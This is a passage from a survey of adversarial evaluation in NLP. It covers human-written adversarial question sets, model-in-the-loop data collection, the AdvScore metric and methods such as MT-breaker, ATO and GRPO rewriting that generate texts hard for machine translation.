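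Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each judged which sentence in each pair was better. They agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Yet they detected only 9% to 20% of the bad pairs, while a single person detected 47%. Nearly all the labels were right, so a checker could agree with the majority often by almost always accepting the label. On 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, the models detected 38% to 46% of the bad pairs, closer to one person's 50%.

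Asking the models to rate each sentence separately caught more bad pairs but also rejected many good ones. Ten small open models scored 18.9 points lower on the good pairs that Gemini rejected this way than on the good pairs it accepted. Removing everything Gemini rejected raised the ten models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs had no effect. Human checkers also tend to reject pairs that are hard for models, but on the French set every model scored higher after Gemini's filtering than after filtering based on the human judgments. Relying on such a filter will therefore remove some of the failures the test was meant to find. However, the filter hardly changed how the models ranked against each other.

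## Questions written by people against a live model

Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the writing of their contrast sets, but other researchers have used a "model in the loop". A person writes a question, the model answers within seconds, and the person can revise the question until the model fails. The writer no longer has to guess which questions models will get wrong, but the questions then depend partly on which model was used.

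### Build It, Break It

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes an early competition between teams of "builders" and "breakers". Builders submitted systems and ran them on a set of unseen sentences. Breakers studied the results and wrote contrastive pairs to find the systems' limits, but they had no live access to the systems, so they could not try out a pair before submitting it.

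Each pair consisted of a sentence from the organisers and an edited copy. A pair "broke" a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. The edit had to be small enough that the failure could be traced to it, and the organisers encouraged breakers to write down their reasoning.

One of the two tasks was close to reading comprehension. A system had to answer "Who beat someone?" from a sentence saying that the team UCD became Dublin champions "by beating St Vincents in the final". Changing this to "when they beat St Vincents" might make the system answer "they" instead of "UCD". Only one team wrote pairs for this task and no outside team built a system for it, so the published results cover the other task, which was judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative.

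Four teams tried to break six systems. Ettinger and colleagues scored each team by the share of its pairs that broke a system, weighted by the system's ordinary accuracy. The teams from Utrecht and Ohio State, which based their edits on knowledge of language, scored 31.2 and 28.7. The Melbourne team, which generated its edits with a program, scored 19.3. The fourth team, which picked 100 sentences from a neural network's output, scored 7.5. Ohio State broke all six systems with one edit that changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough", which turns a criticism into faint praise.

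The competition was less informative about the systems, because a system that gets both sentences in a pair wrong does not count as broken, so a weak system can look robust. The system with the lowest F1 (0.457) broke on 26.0% of the pairs, and the one with the highest (0.528) broke on 25.4%. The consistency measure for contrast sets avoids this problem by counting a set as correct only when every answer is right. Ettinger and colleagues also found that some of the breakers' labels were questionable and some edits were too large, and they recommended independent checks in future.

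### Quiz writers who could see the model's guesses

In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited writers from Quizbowl, a trivia competition between schools and universities, and let them watch a system while they wrote questions. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues that starts hard and gets easier, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. There is no passage to read, so the task tests knowledge as well as language.

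Computers can exploit ordinary Quizbowl questions because a clue that only an expert would recognise may be a keyword unique to one answer. For example, a question that mentions the aria "Un Bel Di" must be about *Madama Butterfly*, so a simple system can answer it without understanding the rest of the question.

The writing software showed the system's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had most influenced them. If the top guess was correct, the software also showed how early in the question the system had found the answer. In one example, the writer began a question about Johannes Brahms with a clue about Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The system answered correctly because Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page. The writer replaced the name with a description of Pohl's job as an archivist in Vienna, and the system guessed Chopin. Later in the question, the phrase "Variations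 on a Theme" led the system back to Brahms, so the writer translated the title into German.

The TrickMe collection has 1,213 questions by 115 authors. They wrote 807 against a search program that matches words with stored text, and 406 against a neural network. Authors could give up and submit a question that had not fooled the system.

People found the TrickMe questions no harder than usual. Experienced players answered 89.7% of a sample of 60 correctly, compared with 84.2% of 60 questions from a national championship. That difference could be due to chance, but the players also answered earlier in the TrickMe questions. The accuracy of a neural network that the question writers had never seen fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on those written against the search program.

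In a live match, the strongest Quizbowl system of the time lost 300–30 to a team of national-level players on 40 of these questions. The same system had beaten a comparable team 475–200 on ordinary ones. The two results are good evidence that the questions exposed a difference between people and machines and were not simply obscure.

Wallace and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 questions by what made them difficult, and some belonged to several groups. Paraphrases of familiar clues appeared in 38%, clues missing from the training data in 26%, and multi-step reasoning in 25%. One multi-step question was about the man honoured by the building where the "I Have a Dream" speech took place, and the system answered "Martin Luther King Jr." instead of "Abraham Lincoln". Logic or arithmetic appeared in only 5%. The set covers many phenomena, but the question writers combined them freely, so a wrong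 answer seldom has one clear cause. Clues missing from the training data also test a system's knowledge more than its understanding of language.

Questions written against the search program also worked against the neural networks, much as AddSent's distractors had transferred between systems, but those written against the neural network hardly affected the search program. To defeat the search program, writers had to remove names and phrases that the neural systems also relied on. The neural network could also fail because of additions that have little effect on a search program. It identified Tiananmen Square from one clue, but not after the writer added an unrelated clue about "the history of shaving".

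### Three reading-comprehension models of rising strength

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) applied the method to reading comprehension and varied the strength of the model, using BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa (a pretrained language model similar to BERT). After training on SQuAD, the three models scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 F1 on its development set.

A paid worker read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. The model then answered the question, and the worker won if the model's F1 against the highlighted answer was 40% or less. The threshold was low so that workers wouldn't win on trivial differences. If the worker highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", F1 would be 80% and the worker would lose. Only questions the worker won on went into the dataset.

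The workers wrote 12,000 questions against each of the three models, at 75 cents per question, or about $27,000 in total. The table shows how often they beat the model, and how well people and newly trained copies of the models did on each set of questions. All scores are F1.

| Model in the loop | Attempts that beat it | People | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 78.5 | 21.3 | 60.5 | 64.3 |
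| BERT | 47.1% | 76.9 | 17.3 | 35.9 | 43.5 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 73.7 | 16.8 | 28.9 | 26.7 |

Stronger models led to questions that were harder for both models and people. Part of this difficulty came from bad questions. Three other workers tried to answer each question in the development and test sets, and Bartolo and colleagues discarded it if none of them gave the intended answer. They discarded 12% of the questions written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. The method tends to produce such errors because a worker who highlights the wrong answer is counted as beating a model that gives the right one. The human scores in the table come from the questions that passed this check. The 47-point gap between people and RoBERTa on the hardest set is still far too large for bad questions to explain.

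The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of a sample of 100 SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of the questions written against BiDAF. The new questions required more paraphrasing, outside knowledge and combining of facts. They also reflected the weaknesses of the model they were written against. Comparisons, such as which of two things is larger, made up 11% of the questions written against BiDAF but only 1% of those against BERT and 3% of those against RoBERTa, probably because BiDAF was worse at them.

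Some questions beat one trained copy of a model but not the model in general. By design, the copy of RoBERTa that the workers wrote questions against answered none of the questions in the resulting set exactly right. Another copy, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, answered 16.1% exactly right.

### Fairness to the model in the loop

In the table, RoBERTa does better than BERT on the questions written against BiDAF and BERT, but slightly worse on those written against RoBERTa. A researcher who tested only on the last set would conclude that BERT was better at reading comprehension.

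Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Most of their evidence comes from automatic filtering, in which a program removes the test items that are easy for one model. They filtered four existing datasets with each of 18 models, then tested all 18 on the remaining items.

Filtering with stronger models generally lowered every model's score. On MultiNLI, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The model used as the filter lost the most points. All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking on the set they had filtered, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Human labellers had disagreed more often on the remaining items, so the models were being compared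 on the items with the most doubtful labels.

Phang and colleagues had much less data on questions written by people. They tested the *Beat the AI* questions and Adversarial NLI, an inference dataset that people wrote in three rounds. RoBERTa scored clearly below chance on the two rounds written against it, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues thought this pointed to the same unfairness, but they did not consider it settled because they had only two models to examine.

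This unfairness is a reason not to rank a model on questions written to defeat it or a closely related model. It matters less when the questions are used to show that a weakness exists, since the questions written against RoBERTa were almost equally hard for BERT. Bartolo and colleagues suggested using several models in the loop, which would make the questions depend less on any one of them. Phang and colleagues noted that filtering with combined models would take more computation and would still favour items with doubtful labels.

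### Do such questions make good training data?

Researchers also hoped that training on these questions would make systems more robust. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They assigned each of 741 workers to write questions meant to fool the model BERT, questions meant to fool the model ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups received the same passages and base pay, but workers facing a model also earned a bonus for each question that fooled it, which could double their pay.

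The researchers then made training sets of equal size from the same passages. The table gives exact-match scores for BERT after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind.

| Training questions | *Beat the AI* (against RoBERTa) | SQuAD | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.1 | 56.4 | 28.6 | 35.1 |
| Random sample of attempts to fool BERT | 12.4 | 51.9 | 24.7 | 30.3 |
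| Only those that fooled BERT | 11.0 | 42.6 | 16.1 | 23.5 |

Training on adversarial questions helped a little on other adversarial questions but hurt on the rest. BERT did significantly better on nine of twelve outside datasets after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones. DROP was an exception for some models. RoBERTa scored 38.1 on it after training on questions meant to fool BERT, compared with 24.4 after ordinary training, but DROP's questions were also written with a model in the loop.

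Keeping only the successful questions made the results worse, perhaps because that selects for wrong labels as well as for difficulty. Selecting them this way also narrowed the range of questions. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus stopped asking for them. A score on a set of these questions does not estimate how often a system fails on ordinary ones, because the writers have avoided whatever the system does well.

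Bartolo and colleagues had reported more encouraging results. BERT scored 69.8 F1 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, after training on 10,000 questions written against BiDAF, compared with 68.2 after training on as many SQuAD questions. But it scored 62.4 after training on questions written against RoBERTa. Mixing the two kinds of data avoided the harm on SQuAD. Adding the questions written against RoBERTa to all of SQuAD raised BERT's score on new questions of that kind from 28.9 to 47.8 and left its SQuAD score unchanged. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, mixing in ordinary data reduced the disadvantage but did not remove it.

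### Repeated rounds

Defenders of the method replied that a single round is too short a trial. If developers retrain the model on the questions that fooled it, the old tricks stop working and writers have to find new ones. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced an open-source website for collecting data this way. Its users look for examples that a model gets wrong but another person would get right.

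In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran the longest test of this argument, with 20 rounds of data collection. The task was natural language inference, and every example concerned one of ten passages. In each round, workers wrote 550 statements with no model, 550 against a model that never changed, and 550 against a model retrained after every round. Other workers checked the labels.

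The final test used about 980 statements that experts had written without a model. For the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. By round 20, the system trained on data from the changing model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, even though it had about 10% fewer training examples. Data from the fixed model gave results in between.

The result from Wallace and colleagues is a good reply to the claim that adversarial data helps only on adversarial tests. However, their test statements were about the same ten passages as the training data, whereas Kaushik and colleagues tested on entirely different datasets. Wallace and colleagues chose so few passages to imitate, at small scale, what years of collection might do for a whole task. The experiment doesn't show how many rounds a broad dataset would need.

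Repeated rounds also don't stop workers from reusing a trick within a round. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) expected this to leave patterns in their *DynaSent* sentiment data that a system could exploit. As a partial remedy, they gave some workers an existing sentence to edit instead of a blank box. Kaushik and colleagues proposed the same for questions.

### Measuring whether a set is still adversarial

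A set that was adversarial for one generation of models may be easy for the next. In Bartolo and colleagues' study, for example, RoBERTa trained on SQuAD and all three new sets scored 74.1 F1 on the questions written against BiDAF, close to the human score of 78.5.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a measure called AdvScore to track this. It is based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the record of who answered what correctly. Here the test-takers are both people and models. The probability of a correct answer is

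$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\beta - \theta)}}$$

where $\beta$ is the test-taker's skill, $\theta$ is the question's difficulty and $\gamma$ is its discriminability, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

Raw success rates don't show whether a question is hard or flawed. Few people may give the expected answer to "Who founded Tbilisi?" or to "What is a capital of Georgia?", whose answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. Stronger players should succeed more often on the first question, but success on the second depends mostly on luck, so its discriminability is close to zero.

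AdvScore combines three quantities for each question:

$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \delta}\,(1 + \kappa)$$

The margin $\mu$ is the predicted chance of success for skilled people minus that for skilled models, where "skilled" means above their own group's average. The discount $\delta$ is the average spread in the predicted chances of the best human players. The bonus $\kappa = 1 - e^{-\gamma}$ rewards discriminability. Sung and colleagues derive it from the total information a question gives about skill, which equals $\gamma$ for this curve.

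In an invented example, the question "Which of Snow White's dwarfs is named after a profession?" has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discriminability of 2. Skilled people have an average skill of 1, and skilled models have an average of 0.

- The chance of success is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 0.73, for people and $1/(1 + e^{1})$, or 0.27, for models. The margin is 0.46.
- Three experts with skills of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 have chances of 0.80, 0.88 and 0.93. On average these differ from their mean by 0.05, so $\delta$ is 0.05.
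- The bonus is $1 - e^{-2}$, or 0.86.

The AdvScore is therefore $0.46 / 1.05 \times 1.86$, or about 0.82. If the discriminability were 0.2, the chances would be 0.52 and 0.48, and the score would drop to about 0.06.

The example also shows a weakness in the discount. Sung and colleagues intended it to penalise ambiguous questions, on which experts disagree, but it measures the spread of the experts' predicted chances of answering correctly, not of their actual answers. At a discriminability of 0.2, all three experts have a chance of about 55%, so $\delta$ falls to 0.01 and the discount almost disappears. Such a question still scores low because its margin is small.

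### How four sets have aged

Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to four datasets, using answers from people and ten models released between 2020 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. One dataset, AdvQA, is their own set of 182 questions. Trivia experts wrote the questions while watching several small models' guesses, and editors removed ambiguous questions. FM2 contains true and false statements from a fact-checking game, and Bamboogle contains two-step questions such as "Who was the father of the father of psychoanalysis?"

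| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin | Disagreement | Discriminability bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

A negative score means that skilled models did better than skilled people. Sung and colleagues recalculated the scores for each year as new models appeared. TrickMe was the most adversarial set in 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA's score fell the least. Better models are one explanation for the declines, but similar questions may also have entered the models' training data.

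AdvQA's lead is less impressive than it looks. Its writers competed for prizes based on AdvScore, and its editors removed weak questions. Expert trivia teams and online workers answered AdvQA, while only online workers answered Bamboogle. One person, asked who directed the highest-grossing film, replied "No idea". Comparing a model with people who don't know the facts shows little about whether it can reason in two steps.

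Questions can stay hard for stronger models than the ones they were written against. AdvQA's writers worked in 2023 with models that were already small for the time, yet GPT-4 still failed some of their questions. One question asks which play remains after taking four from "a group including Barnard and Smith". Barnard and Smith are two of the Seven Sisters colleges, so the answer is *Three Sisters*. Questions that needed this kind of common sense tended to have higher AdvScores.

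In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents in 24 trivia matches. The agents were built on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Expert writers wrote the questions using a similar adversarial process, but aimed to make them hard for both people and machines. The agents' accuracy on the questions ranged from 30% to 80%. When they interrupted a question to answer, people were wrong 20.0% of the time and agents 29.4%. These error rates reflect judgment about when to answer as well as knowledge.

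One agent was 90% confident that a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat referred to Willy Wonka, but the correct answer was Christ. Another was asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. It reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and chose carbon instead of nitrogen.

Gor and colleagues did not calculate AdvScores, and the models in both studies are older than the leading ones of late 2026. The positive scores of AdvQA and TrickMe therefore apply to the models of 2024, and either set may now be easier for machines than for people.

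## Machine-written texts that are hard to translate

Strong translation systems make so few mistakes on ordinary text that researchers learn little from testing them on it. In WMT's 2024 competition, people scored translations from 0 to 100. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100, and that the top English-to-Spanish systems made almost no errors.

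People can write harder tests, as they do for WMT's test suites, but a program can also search for or write texts that systems translate badly. The programs in this section often change what a text means. The old reference translation then no longer applies, and neither does Michel and colleagues' rule that an edit must preserve the source's meaning. The new text only has to make sense and have a good translation. Without a reference, the program has to rely on quality estimation, so errors in the estimates affect both which texts it chooses and how hard they appear.

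### Looking for hard texts that already exist

Proietti and colleagues define the difficulty score $d_{m,l}(x)$ of a text $x$, for a translator $m$ and a target language $l$, as the quality score of the translation that $m$ produces, so a lower score means a harder text. If raters give one text's translation 60 and another's 90, the first text is harder for that translator in that language.

A difficulty estimator tries to predict this score before anyone has translated the text. To test estimators, Proietti and colleagues compared each one's ranking of texts with the ranking by human scores, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For each target language, they averaged $\tau$ over all the translators, and then they averaged the results over the languages. With $K$ languages and $n_l$ translators into language $l$, the final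 figure is

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{l=1}^{K} \left( \frac{\tau_{1,l} + \tau_{2,l} + \dots + \tau_{n_l,l}}{n_l} \right)$$

where $\tau_{m,l}$ compares the estimator's ranking with the human ranking for translator $m$ and language $l$.

| Estimator | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Rarity of the words | −0.040 |
| Complexity of the sentence structure | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o, told the target language | 0.080 |
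| Length of the text | 0.121 |
| Translating with four other systems and estimating the quality | 0.177 |
| Sentinel | 0.182 |
| Upper limit for any method that sees only the source text | 0.224 |

Sentinel is a neural network trained to predict human ratings from the source text alone, like the control metric in Lavie and colleagues' comparison. It came closest to the limit. GPT-4o did worse than counting the words.

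The limit is low because translators differ in what they find hard. The difficulty scores of four machine systems correlated with each other at 0.15 to 0.22, and with a human translator's scores at 0.11 to 0.14. A text that is hard for one strong system is therefore only slightly more likely than average to be hard for another, and the increase is even smaller for a human translator.

When Proietti and colleagues used the estimators to pick the hardest part of the 2024 test set, the texts selected with Sentinel had clearly lower human scores than a random selection. One of the difficult texts was "City get a nice easy draw at home", and one of the easy ones was "Washington". But Sentinel gives too much weight to length. Its difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with text length, compared with 0.22 for difficulty based on human scores.

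An estimator also needs a large supply of texts to choose from. WMT's organisers filtered natural texts for difficulty in 2025, and subtitled their report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025), Xu, Zouhar and colleagues searched the open Internet, treating the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler who must divide a limited number of coins between slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each topic is a machine, and a payout is a text that systems translate badly. The aim is to find productive topics without wasting too much effort on the others.

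Most natural text is easy to translate, so a program has to search a lot of it to find a few hard examples. This scarcity is the main argument for writing new texts.

### How MT-breaker edits a text

The simplest way to generate a text that is hard to translate is to ask a language model for one. Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* and got little variety. The model kept producing "It is what it is", the sentence about the quick brown fox, and tongue-twisters about geese and gargoyles. Zouhar and colleagues suspect that language models imitate what people on the Internet call hard to translate, which usually means hard for a human translator.

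To find a better method, they interviewed seven people with at least two years' experience of developing or evaluating translation systems. Each tried to make a system fail while thinking aloud. All seven edited text from the Internet at some point. After finding a small error, six of them changed the same text to provoke a bigger one before trying anything new. The participants started from material such as idioms, archaic expressions and song lyrics. If no error appeared, some gave up on an idea after one or two attempts and others after ten.

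MT-breaker automates this process. It usually starts from an existing text, called a seed.

1. The translation system under attack translates the text.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main experiments, reads all the versions so far with their translations and writes a new version that should be harder.
3. After ten rounds, a program estimates the quality of every translation and keeps the source text with the lowest score.

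The quality score is the average of two estimates, one from a prompted Gemini model and one from MetricX, a learned metric from Google. Some of the practitioners had also tried broken grammar and random characters, but Zouhar and colleagues told the model to keep its edits grammatical, partly because quality estimators are unreliable on garbled text.

One seed was a pilot's remark, "Going back up tomorrow and we're doing stalls and slow flight." In the version after five rounds, the pilot was practising "to nail it on the checkride" (a practical flying exam). The system mistranslated "checkride" into German as "Prüfungsfahrt", which suggests a driving test. A pilot might well say the English sentence.

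Zouhar and colleagues attacked four systems (Google Translate, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in five target languages, using 100 English seeds from WMT 2024. The table compares the original texts with texts from a single prompt and from MT-breaker, with and without a seed. All scores run from 0 to 100, and a language model judged naturalness and word rarity.

| | Original | Single prompt, hardest of ten | MT-breaker with seed | MT-breaker without seed |
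|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation quality (Gemini) | 89.8 | 73.9 | 67.5 | 45.4 |
| Translation quality (MetricX) | 87.3 | 72.9 | 76.8 | 57.9 |
| Naturalness of the source | 92.9 | 54.2 | 82.7 | 29.8 |
| Rarity of the words | 17.7 | 46.1 | 35.7 | 54.8 |
| Number of different topics | 247 | 131 | 262 | 148 |

Without a seed, MT-breaker produced by far the hardest texts, but also the least natural. With a seed, it kept the variety of the original texts and most of their naturalness. These texts were easier to translate than those from a single prompt according to Gemini's quality estimates, but harder according to MetricX's.

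Some of the fall in scores comes from choosing the lowest score. A single prompt produced texts with an average Gemini score of 81.9, and keeping the hardest of every ten lowered this to 73.9 without any editing. Part of that difference is noise in the scores. In one Czech run that Zouhar and colleagues print in full, three rounds have the same English sentence and translation, but Gemini scored them 70, 62 and 60. The original texts were not selected this way, so the fairest comparison for MT-breaker is with the hardest of ten.

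Showing the editing model the quality scores did not help it make texts harder to translate. In runs without a seed, showing the scores even raised the final Gemini score from 45.4 to 60.0. Zouhar and colleagues think a model that saw the scores kept working on its most successful text, which was often a dead end, while a model without them tried a wider range of texts.

### Why these texts cannot rank systems

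MT-breaker looks for weaknesses in one system, so the resulting test is unfair to that system. The table shows average quality estimates for texts written without a seed. MT-breaker never targeted OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Texts written against | Google Translate | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system (original texts) | 85.6 | 89.3 | 89.9 | 89.2 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 58.1 | 65.8 | 58.9 | 66.2 | 76.4 |
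| Gemini 2.5 | 56.4 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| All four systems together | 53.3 | 59.4 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 76.5 |

Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 are nearly equal on the original texts. Gemini 2.5 leads by seven points on texts written against Gemini 2.0 and trails by ten on texts written against Gemini 2.5. A researcher could therefore make either model look better by choosing which one to write the texts against. Phang and colleagues found the same kind of bias when they used one model to filter test sets.

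The difficulty partly transfers between systems. Every system, including o4-mini, lost at least 15 points on every set in the table. It also partly transfers between languages. Texts written to be hard to translate into Czech lowered the average Czech score from 84.2 to 42.3 and the German score from 92.5 to 74.4.

Zouhar and colleagues therefore advise against using texts built against one system to compare others. They suggest instead that developers attack a system to find weaknesses to work on, and that researchers comparing two systems attack each one separately and compare each system's score on its own set. By this measure, Gemini 2.0 scored 58.9, Gemini 2.5 57.1, Gemma 3 54.6 and Google Translate 45.1. This comparison treats the systems more equally, but it assumes that the editing model is equally good at attacking all of them. A low score may mean that a system is weak or that this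 editing model finds its weak points easily.

Attacking several systems at once reduces the dependence on any one of them. In the last row of the table, which shows a combined attack, the two Gemini models are again less than a point apart. The set from this attack was no harder for o4-mini than the sets built against a single Gemini model, but with seeds or single prompts, the combined attack was usually harder for o4-mini than most of the individual ones.

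### Texts that are hard for people too

A low machine score does not show whether a text is adversarial or simply hard for everyone. Zouhar and colleagues had professionals translate the texts built against Gemini 2.5 in Czech and German. Other professionals then rated the human and machine translations by marking each error and its severity, which gives an error-based score (MQM), and by giving an overall score (ESA).

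| Translator | Rating | Original | MT-breaker with seed | MT-breaker without seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Based on errors | 93.8 | 86.8 | 81.1 |
| Professional | Based on errors | 92.8 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Overall | 68.0 | 65.3 | 54.9 |
| Professional | Overall | 69.4 | 67.2 | 54.5 |

By overall score, the texts were as hard for professionals as for Gemini. On the seedless texts, the professionals lost 15 points and Gemini lost 13. Zouhar and colleagues conclude from these results that the texts are also hard for people. The error-based scores complicate this conclusion, because on them Gemini lost nearly 13 points and the professionals fewer than four.

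The results also differ by language. In Czech, the professionals' error-based score was slightly higher on seedless texts than on the originals (91.0 versus 89.8), while Gemini's fell from 90.0 to 72.4, so those texts fit the definition of an adversarial test fairly well. In German, both scores were about eight points lower on seedless texts. But the German translators left 53% of the seedless texts untranslated, compared with 4% in Czech, and the scores cover only texts that the professionals translated. The texts they gave up on may be hard, but they aren't evidence that a machine made an avoidable mistake.

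The seeded texts avoid most of this problem, since translators left only 1.5% of them untranslated. But they were much easier than the automatic scores suggested. Gemini's quality estimate for its own translations of these texts fell by 18 points, from 91.8 to 73.9, while the human overall score fell by less than three points and the error-based score by seven.

### Replacing words by gradient

In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) used gradients to replace a few words at a time, instead of having a language model edit the text. Their method, Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO), uses Sentinel to predict how hard the text is to translate and follows the gradient to replacements that should raise the predicted difficulty. It doesn't translate anything during the search. Ebrahimi and colleagues had used the same kind of gradient-based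 estimate to choose letters.

If the search used Sentinel alone, it would soon produce nonsense. ATO therefore minimises a sum of three terms for each text $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = D(t) - 20 \log P(\text{acceptable} \mid t) + 50\,(1 - \cos(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{h}}))$$

$D(t)$ is the quality that Sentinel predicts for a translation of the text. The middle term penalizes bad grammar, based on a classifier's probability that the text is acceptable English. In the last term, $\mathbf{h}$ is a vector that represents the text and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average over all the texts the search is currently working on, so this term discourages texts that are very different from the rest.

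ATO uses beam search, which develops many versions of a text at once, because a replacement that looks bad at first may lead to a better text later. In each round, it computes gradients for about 50 versions, shortlists the most promising replacements and tries a random sample of them. It keeps the versions with the lowest $\mathcal{L}$ and adds 15 random ones so that the search doesn't get stuck.

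Kalikman and colleagues tested two forms of the method. ATO-Direct replaces whole words with others from a list of about 10,000. ATO-TwoPhase can also use fragments of words, which gives it more options but often produces gibberish. It then runs a new search on the gibberish to lower its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

In one example, the first phase turned the sentence "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The second phase turned that into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." The result is good English, but it keeps only "today" from the original meaning. It is also hard to see why it would be difficult to translate, although the estimated difficulty rose from 53% to 71%.

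Kalikman and colleagues altered 200 short texts and had three systems translate them into five languages. They scored the translations with xCOMET, a learned metric, without using reference translations. In a smaller study, 13 people rated versions of 25 texts and their NLLB translations on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Text | xCOMET | Grammar of the source (people) | Plausibility of the source (people) | Translation quality (people) |
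|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrased by a program | 0.88 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Two words replaced by a language model | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| ATO-Direct | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

ATO-TwoPhase lowered xCOMET scores the most, and all three systems did worse on its texts. But in people's ratings, the grammar of the English fell by 1.6 points and translation quality by only 0.4, and the margins of error for translations of the original and altered texts overlap. Perplexity did not reflect the drop in grammar, since its average was about the same for ATO-TwoPhase as for the original texts.

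A comparison in the paper's appendix makes the fall in xCOMET less impressive. Kalikman and colleagues also replaced two words in each text with randomly chosen common words. This lowered the average xCOMET across the same systems and languages to about 0.75, well below the 0.82 for ATO-TwoPhase, so it is easy to produce a low score by damaging the text. The case for ATO depends on its texts being more sensible than the randomly altered ones, but the human raters did not see the random versions.

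Some of the failures are real. In a text about a fight at the Dollywood theme park, NLLB translated one sentence correctly before the edit but left it out entirely afterward. Other failures are harder to blame on the system. ATO produced a text about a pump with a "lifetime manufacturer joist", and NLLB skipped the word "joist". A person could translate the word literally but couldn't say what it means in that sentence.

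### A rewriter trained by rewards

MT-breaker and ATO have to run a new search for every text. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) instead trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, to write a harder version at the first attempt. They used a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several versions of the same text, a program scores each one, and training makes the versions with above-average scores more likely.

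For an original text $x$ and a rewrite $y$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{diff}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{length}} + 0.8\,r_{\text{meaning}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{acceptable}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{errors}}$$

The main term depends on how much the estimated translation quality, QE, has fallen:

$$r_{\text{diff}} = 5\,(\text{QE}(x) - \text{QE}(y)), \text{ limited to between } -2 \text{ and } 2$$

The other terms reward rewrites that have good grammar and are similar to the original in length and meaning. To score meaning, a program compares vectors that represent the two texts. The rewrite gets 0.5 if their similarity is at least 0.70 and −0.5 otherwise.

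With these weights, failing the meaning test lowers the reward by 0.8. A further fall of 0.16 in estimated quality offsets this, so the reward discourages a change of meaning but does not prevent it. Zogaj and colleagues intended this. An earlier version that gave more reward for closer similarity led the model to make only minimal edits.

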